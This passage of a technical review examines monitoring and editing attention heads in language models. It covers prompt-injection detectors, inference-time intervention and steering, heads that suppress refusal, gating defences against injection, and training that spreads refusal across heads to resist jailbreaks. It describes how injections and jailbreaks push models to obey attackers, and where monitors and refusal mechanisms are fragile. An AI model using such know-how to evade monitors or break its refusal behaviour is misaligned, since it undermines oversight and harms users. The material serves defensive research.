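Neither study tested a head-level monitor, so these successes don't show that the residual stream is better than heads. The tasks also differ. Recognizing a request about a weapon depends on what the text means, and attention weights contain little information about that. They do measure which tokens the model draws on, which partly determines whether a document has taken control of an answer.

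In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes in Llama-3.1-8B to recognise 55 kinds of harmful request. They trained the probes first on the output of the attention layers and then on the residual stream, and compared the two.

| | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy on new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Residual stream | 0.89 | 0.60 |

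The attention output was slightly better, but neither probe generalised well. The new harmless prompts were school mathematics problems, which should be easy to distinguish from requests for help with a crime, yet 0.65 isn't far above guessing. The study also isn't evidence for monitoring individual heads, since the attention output combines the outputs of all the heads in a layer.

For prompt injection, whether attention-head monitors beat residual-stream probes depends on the attack and on how researchers build the probe. Kawasaki and Lee trained a classifier on the last layer of the residual stream. It rivalled AttnDA on most of the datasets it was trained on, but when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, its average AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.79 for AttnDA. They suggest that a classifier with thousands of inputs can memorise keywords,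 while one with a few hundred attention scores is less able to. The last layer may also be a poor choice. PIShield, which chooses its layer using validation data, did far better than Attention Tracker on Gemma when attacks the model obeyed and attacks it resisted were counted together.

On present evidence, attention is the better signal of whether an injection is taking effect, but monitoring for harmful content has been better tested on the residual stream. Attention Tracker also needs very little data. It uses 60 sentences, compared with the 680 pairs of prompts used for PIShield in Gupta and Tembey's test.

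### Getting at the attention weights

A monitor can copy the residual stream with little overhead, but attention weights are often unavailable because fast attention code returns the mixture of values without the weights that produced it. Gupta and Tembey had to switch to slower "eager" code for Attention Tracker, while the other four methods could use the fast version.

Eager attention code stores a full grid of attention weights for every head, and each grid grows with the square of the text's length. Kawasaki and Lee found that storing these grids raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes at 2,048 tokens, while their residual-stream classifier needed 2.2 gigabytes. At 8,192 tokens, four times the length, the grids would take 16 times as much memory, or roughly 126 gigabytes, so this method would be infeasible for very long agent transcripts.

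This overhead is partly avoidable. Attention Tracker, AttnDA and BASIS use only the last token's row of attention weights. For a 2,048-token input, that is 2,048 numbers per head instead of the full matrix of about 4.2 million. Kawasaki and Lee suggest computing only that row, but haven't yet built a version that does. AlignSentinel couldn't do this, because it needs the weights for every token of the untrusted input.

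Hybrid models are a harder limit because some of their layers have no softmax weights for Attention Tracker to read. The Qwen model with 19 selected heads has full attention in only every fourth layer, so Attention Tracker can read 10 of its 40 layers. Most of Kimi K3's layers would pose the same problem. Attention Tracker still worked well on Qwen, so partial coverage can be enough, but a monitor that scores well on a conventional model may not do so on its hybrid successor.

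The monitor also needs the exact position where the trusted instruction ends and the untrusted data begins. Kawasaki and Lee found that Attention Tracker's original code could add a second start-of-text marker, which shifted these boundaries by one token in several models. An application that mixes instructions and data more freely may have no clear boundary between them.

### Carrying a signal and doing the job

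A successful monitor, like any good probe, shows that some heads carry a usable signal, but not that those heads cause the model to follow an injected instruction. The 19 heads in Qwen might carry the instruction into the answer, or they might only reflect earlier layers' processing that already determined whether the model would follow it. Ablating the heads and counting how often the model still follows the instruction would help settle this. None of these tests of Attention Tracker included such an experiment, and Gupta and Tembey list causal interventions as future work.

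The second probe in BASIS gives some heads positive weights, which Qin and colleagues interpret as a sign that these heads attend more to the trusted instruction when an attack succeeds. Such a head is useful to the monitor, but it probably doesn't carry the attacker's order into the answer. A positive weight could even mean that the head only helps the probe correct for noise in another head.

The gap remains in a model built only for detection. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a small transformer that classifies prompts as injections or harmless. They scored each head by how much its output shifted the classification and how much it contributed to the residual stream, and found that a few heads in the last two layers dominated. Yet ablating the six dominant heads lowered the classifier's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, by at most 0.015, from 0.912 to 0.897.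 At worst, the classifier missed 273 more attacks out of roughly 10,000.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that the network has redundant heads, which is plausible, although self-repair could also hide part of the effect. They didn't remove six random heads for comparison, so it isn't clear that the six dominant heads matter more than others. Watching those six would probably let someone predict many of this classifier's verdicts, but switching them off would change few verdicts.

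## Does editing heads change behaviour as intended?

The best-known way to change a model's behaviour by editing attention heads is inference-time intervention (ITI). Li, Patel and colleagues used it in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) to make models answer questions more truthfully.

### Pushing heads towards the truth

Li and colleagues worked with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and false answers. The method has four steps:

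1. Run the model on each question with one of its answers attached, and record every head's output at the last token, before the output matrix.
2. Train a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, and keep the heads whose probes do best on held-out answers.
3. For each of these heads, find the direction that leads from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones.
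4. While the model writes its own answers, add a fixed amount of that direction to the head's output at every token.

If $z_h$ is head $h$'s mixture of values at the current token, the edited layer computes

$$\text{output} = \sum_h (z_h + \alpha\, \sigma_h \theta_h)\, W_O^h.$$

Here $\theta_h$ is the direction, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along it, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. For heads that were not selected, $\theta_h$ is zero. With $\sigma_h = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 15$, for example, the edit moves the head's output by 3.

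In LLaMA-7B, the best probe was right 83.3% of the time, while many others did no better than chance. The researchers edited 48 of the 1,024 heads, with a strength of 15. Because "I have no comment" always counts as true, they multiplied the truthfulness score by a score for informativeness. Editing the heads raised this product from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

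The edit had side effects. Alpaca's loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.56 to 2.92. Another model, Vicuna, became much more truthful, but judging by its scores, the informative share of its answers fell from about 93% to 84%. On the other hand, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on MMLU, which was not used to design the edit, rose from 35.7% to 40.2%. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt worked better than ITI on LLaMA-7B, scoring 49.5% against 43.5%.

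Which heads were edited seemed to matter. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, editing the selected heads raised the score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while editing all heads raised it only to 35.4%. This suggested that the selected heads have a special connection to truthfulness.

### Random heads can do as well

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tested that conclusion on Alpaca-7B. It compared the 16 heads with the best probes against 16 random sets of 16 heads. The original ITI edit worked far better on the selected heads than on random ones, where it often had no noticeable effect.

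This comparison isn't quite fair, because ITI uses the same recorded activations to choose the heads and to compute the directions. A head with a poor probe also gets a noisy direction, so it might fail because the edit is bad rather than because the head is in the wrong place. The researchers therefore searched for the best edit at each location. For a chosen set of heads $S$, the optimized edit adds

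$$(a \cdot z) \sum_{h \in S} b_h W_O^h$$

to the layer's output, where $z$ is the outputs of all the layer's heads side by side. Training adjusts $a$, which sets the strength of the edit on each token, and $b_h$, which sets its direction. The goal is to make true answers more likely relative to false ones.

Optimized edits at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as the same kind of edit trained without restriction to particular heads, which the researchers used as a stand-in for full fine-tuning. But optimized edits at random sets of 16 heads often worked just as well, even though those same sets had looked useless under the original edit.

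Sixteen heads may give an optimizer too much freedom, so the researchers optimized a separate edit for each of 24 heads drawn at random. Edits to five of the heads matched full fine-tuning, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. If the same proportion held across the model, single-head edits would match fine-tuning at about 200 heads, although a sample of 24 leaves a wide margin of error.

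These single-head edits are less local than their name suggests. The formula restricts only $b_h$, so an edit can use information from all 32 heads in the layer to decide how strongly to act, though it writes the result only through the chosen head. This doesn't restore support for the original conclusion, because the heads with the best probes had the same advantage. Of the 24 heads, 19 fell short, so either location still mattered to some extent or the optimizer sometimes failed to find a good edit.

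### What a successful edit proves

The two heads in the first worked example show why an edit can work even on a head that isn't normally responsible for the behaviour. Their output matrices are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1). Suppose later layers give more truthful answers when the third slot of the residual stream is higher. Adding 2 to head 1's result or subtracting 2 from head 2's result raises that slot by 2. Both edits work because later layers respond only to the total, but they have different side effects, since the first also changes the first slot and the second also changes the second.

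ITI has this property too. Li and colleagues point out that it adds a single constant vector to the residual stream at each edited layer, however many heads are selected there, and that this vector can be built into the model's weights in advance. The choice of heads determines which vectors ITI can add, but the edit doesn't depend on what those heads are computing on a given token.

A successful edit shows that someone can control the behaviour from a location. It doesn't show that the model normally produces the behaviour there, or that a monitor could rely on watching that location. For monitoring, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* suggests the stricter standard that the location should be unique or at least necessary.

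Two results still favour the selected heads. The simple edit, which an engineer without the time or data to optimize would use, worked much better on them. Even with optimized edits, they kept a small advantage at ranking fixed true answers above false ones. They may therefore have some connection to the model's knowledge, although the researchers warn that this isn't rigorous evidence of localization either.

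Steering random heads doesn't always work either. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), researchers steered the heads with the largest direct effects when instructions conflicted. Steering a random half of all heads instead was substantially worse in every setting and made the model's output collapse about 17 times as often. Steering only the heads they had rejected was worse still.

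Activation patching is better evidence than an optimized edit because it uses a value that the model itself produces. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) examines cases in which a persuasive appeal led a model to abandon the correct answer. Restoring a single head's output recovered between 36% and 73% of the correct answer's lost probability in four models. Because no optimizer could have introduced a new signal, the head probably helps carry the appeal's effect into the answer.

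Researchers can also read a property from a model's activations without being able to control it. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a 3-million-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle and could predict from its activations whether it would reach the right answer, with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the reasoning. The directions for correctness were most stable in attention heads. But none of the directions they found consistently improved the model's reasoning, including those they optimized for that purpose.

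### Head edits against other kinds of steering

Some studies find that steering heads works better than steering the residual stream. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that steering the residual stream or MLP layers could reduce sycophancy but often degraded the text, while steering heads gave more stable control. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found the same for personality and style, using a small set of heads. The residual stream combines the outputs of many components, so a direction computed there is more likely to include unrelated differences.

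Steering a small set of heads isn't always best. In *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025), steering worked best with about 38% of all heads.

*LocUS* (Tallini, Basile et al., 2026) compared ITI with a standard residual-stream method that adds the difference between two average activations at every layer. It tested how well each method reduced toxicity, positive sentiment and sycophancy in three model families. ITI did better in five of the nine cases, one of them by a trivial margin, but it was worse at reducing toxicity in all three models and increased it in two.

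The paper's own method selects heads whose outputs resemble words related to the target, then edits only the matching directions inside those heads. It beat the residual-stream method in eight of the nine cases. The edits barely reduced general knowledge but often made the text less natural. Using the method against sycophancy in DeepSeek-7B raised perplexity from 10.7 to 20.4. A polysemantic head may need this kind of partial edit, whereas editing one parameter component can change a behaviour in several heads at once.

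The broadest comparison is less favourable to heads. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, tested ITI, four residual-stream methods and prompting on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They also tested SAE steering, but only on Gemma. The benchmark, released in October 2026, has five kinds of task:

- Following a format, such as writing only in lowercase. The steered model sees just the question, so the edit has to supply the instruction.
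- Deciding whether to call a tool, ask for missing details or do neither, including in conversations with several turns.
- Solving mathematics problems.
- Shortening the reasoning without losing accuracy.
- Judging whether a command that an agent is about to run is safe.

The table gives the results for Gemma.

| | Format | First tool decision | Multi-turn tool use | Mathematics | Change in reasoning length | Accuracy after shortening | Judging safety |
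|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.5 | 38.7 | 0.5 | 50.4 | 0 | 48.4 | 33.8 |
| ITI | 0.5 | 44.8 | 0.7 | 50.7 | −2.1 | 46.0 | 29.3 |
| Residual stream, four methods | 30.3–34.0 | 39.5–44.8 | 0.8–1.2 | 49.6–51.1 | −1.0 to −2.3 | 48.4–49.4 | 33.8–51.1 |
| SAE | 19.2 | 46.3 | 1.2 | 49.6 | −1.0 | 48.6 | 33.8 |
| Prompting | 89.9 | 65.7 | 1.0 | 47.9 | −38.4 | 43.8 | 48.9 |

*All figures are percentages.*

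ITI matched the best residual-stream method at the first tool decision but failed completely at the format task. On Qwen and Llama, it did worse than every residual-stream method at both. Its format score was 3.2% on Qwen, where every residual-stream method scored at least 38%, and 1.4% on Llama, where they all scored at least 25%. ITI's best result was probably on Qwen, where it raised accuracy on 30 hard competition problems from 10% to 23%. That is only four more correct answers, and one residual-stream method gained five.

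ITI's format and safety scores on Qwen are identical to the unedited model's. The edit may have been too weak, in which case a different strength or number of heads might have helped. This benchmark is therefore good evidence that ITI isn't a reliable general tool, but weaker evidence about how well editing heads could work.

Residual-stream steering also had serious problems. On Llama, three of the four methods shortened the reasoning by about a fifth, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to between 30.6% and 33.8%. No internal method could make any of the models end with a particular sentence, which prompting did easily. But prompting can't fully replace editing, because a model may ignore its instructions or an attacker may override them.

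### Damping heads that suppress refusal

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it at each token of that thinking. In several models with weak safety training, the probe's score stayed high while the model thought about a harmful request, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. The researchers suspected that some heads were suppressing the refusal at that point.

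To find them, they took each head's contribution to the residual stream by itself and gave it to the probe. Heads that lowered the score became candidates. They then multiplied the output of these heads by a factor $\gamma$,

$$\text{head output} = \gamma\, A_h X W_V^h,$$

where $\gamma = 1$ leaves the head unchanged and $\gamma = 0$ removes it. They also rescaled the result to keep its overall size stable. Removing 3% of the heads brought the share of harmful requests that succeeded below 10%. Before any intervention, the rates for two of the models ranged from 19% to 38%, depending on the model and the benchmark.

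This edit works in practice on its main target, but the ablation results cover only refusal and harmful answers, so they don't show whether the edited models also refuse harmless requests or reason less well. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that superposition could cause the edit to damage other abilities, and that self-repair could limit its effect. Removing many heads could also make the generated text incoherent.

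The preferred method was to retrain the models. The probe identified the 700 training examples, out of about 40,000, in which refusal dropped the most. Training on these reduced the attack success rate on one benchmark from about 32% to 5% in one model and from 31% to 3% in the other. Accuracy on a hard general exam fell by one point or less. The internal signal was at least as useful for choosing training data as for choosing heads to switch off.

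### A separate gate for every head

The best case for editing at the level of heads comes from a defence against prompt injection. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, gave each head learned gates that control how strongly it attends to trusted and untrusted text. They label every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template. If $c_i$ is the label of token $i$, the attention weights become

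$$A_h[i,j] = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \log \sigma\big(g^h_{c_i,c_j}\big)\right).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns each learned number $g$ into a gate between 0 and 1. Adding the gate's logarithm to an attention score multiplies the corresponding weight by the gate before the softmax rescales the weights. If a head puts 0.4 of its attention on the user's request and 0.6 on an injected instruction, gates of 1 and 0.1 turn these weights into 0.4 and 0.06, which the softmax rescales to about 0.87 and 0.13.

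The researchers trained only the gates, using examples to reward the model for following the user and penalize it for following the injection. For Llama-3.3-70B, this meant training 46,080 parameters, compared with 349 million for SecAlign, a leading fine-tuning defence. The researchers then trained another language model to write injections against each defence. The strongest attacker succeeded 99% of the time against the undefended Llama model, 82% against SecAlign and 1% against the gates. On gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 97%, 85% and 10%. An attacker with full access to gpt-oss-20b's internals could still break the gates, but needed about three times as much computation to succeed half the time.

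The gates had small side effects on most tests. With five examples in the prompt, gpt-oss-20b scored 67.2% on a general exam with the gates, 68.3% without them and 59.4% with SecAlign. The clear exception was AgentDyn, a benchmark of changing agent tasks. When there was no attack, the gates reduced the share of these tasks that Llama completed from 33.7% to 18.3%.

To check whether the heads needed different gates, the researchers also reduced attention to untrusted text by the same factor everywhere in gpt-oss-20b.

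| | AgentDojo, tasks completed | AgentDojo, attacks that worked | AgentDyn, tasks completed | AgentDyn, attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gate everywhere, weights cut to about a quarter | 60.8% | 11.1% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
| Same gate everywhere, weights cut to about a tenth | 50.8% | 1.5% | 31.6% | 5.0% |
| Learned gates | 59.6% | 1.1% | 45.9% | 3.9% |

*Tasks completed are measured under attack. The learned gates come from several training runs, so the two benchmarks may show different runs.*

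A uniform reduction either lets many attacks through or stops the model from doing its work. Learned gates avoid most of this trade-off. But the uniform version uses one setting for every layer and head, so the comparison can't show that the improvement comes from variation between heads rather than between layers. A version with one learned gate table per layer would test that directly.

Most of the learned gates shift heads' attention away from untrusted text, but a minority shift it towards that text. With only this minority on, gpt-oss-20b pointed out injected instructions in emails 28% of the time, compared with 11% with no gates and 3% with all of them. An edit that stops the model from obeying an injection can therefore also make it less likely to warn about one.

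The defence adjusts every head rather than a few "injection heads", and Shilov and colleagues say that instruction following is spread across many heads and layers. Heads are useful here because each has its own attention pattern, which the designer can adjust separately. Like Attention Tracker, the method doesn't work directly on linear attention.

### Repairing a model through 17 heads

An exploratory experiment from August 2026 used heads to repair a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to give bad medical advice. The researcher ran the fine-tuned model and the original on the same question, then copied selected activations from the original into the fine-tuned model. A search over 784 heads and 224 slices of MLP layers selected 17 heads in layers 12 to 19.

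Another language model, which didn't know which version had written each answer, judged the answers to 36 new questions.

| | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Bad model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Bad model with 17 heads copied | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Bad model with safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Bad model with one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |

The repair almost matched the original model and did much better than removing a single direction. On a multiple-choice test, copying the chosen heads also had a far larger effect than copying 17 random units. A similar repair on a Llama model raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model.

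The fine-tuning had changed weights in the MLP layers, so those 17 heads probably carried its effects further into the model rather than storing the bad advice. Copying their activations from the original model also brings in the results of that model's earlier layers, and another set of heads might carry enough of the same information. The experiment used only one training run per model, and this form of the repair requires running two models at once. Still, the experiment shows that a group of heads can be a better target than one direction when a behaviour is spread out.

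### Spreading safety across more heads

Some studies have found that a model's refusals depend on relatively few heads. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes models fragile, because an attack only has to get around those few heads. It proposes training models so that many heads contribute to refusal.

Their method randomly switches off heads during safety training. If $m_h$ is 1 when head $h$ stays on and 0 when it is off, and $\beta$ is the chance of switching it off, each layer computes

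$$\text{output} = \sum_h \frac{m_h}{1-\beta}\, A_h X W_V^h W_O^h.$$

Dividing by $1-\beta$ keeps the average output the same. At $\beta = 0.5$, about half the heads are off at any time and the rest have their outputs doubled. Because any particular head may be off, the model has to learn to refuse with many different combinations of heads.

Huang and colleagues trained each model on its own responses to 256 harmful requests with $\beta = 0.5$, and on its responses to ordinary requests with every head on. The training objective is

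$$0.2\,L_{\text{harmful}}(\beta = 0.5) + 0.8\,L_{\text{ordinary}}(\beta = 0),$$

where each $L$ is the usual loss for predicting the response. The second part is there to preserve the model's normal abilities. They then tested four attacks that try to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

| | Harmful answers before training | Harmful answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38–100% | 0–0.7% |
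| Llama-3-8B | 74–100% | 0–1.3% |
| Qwen-7B | 81–100% | 0–2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 75–100% | 0.7–21% |

*Each range covers the four attacks.*

MMLU scores fell by at most 1.2 points. Llama-2 refused slightly more harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 79% to 81%, while the other three models refused slightly fewer.

These are large improvements, but the comparison is with the original models, which had no extra safety training. Fine-tuning on the same examples with every head on would show how much of the gain comes from spreading refusal across heads. *NeuronGuard* (2026) applies a more targeted version of the idea to neurons, training the model to refuse both normally and with its main safety neurons switched off. This forces other neurons to contribute to refusal.

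If this kind of training works as intended, it will make some head-level tools less useful. Monitoring a few refusal heads would capture less of the process, and engineers would have to change many heads to adjust refusal. A safety behaviour concentrated in a few heads is easier to inspect and edit, but also easier to break.
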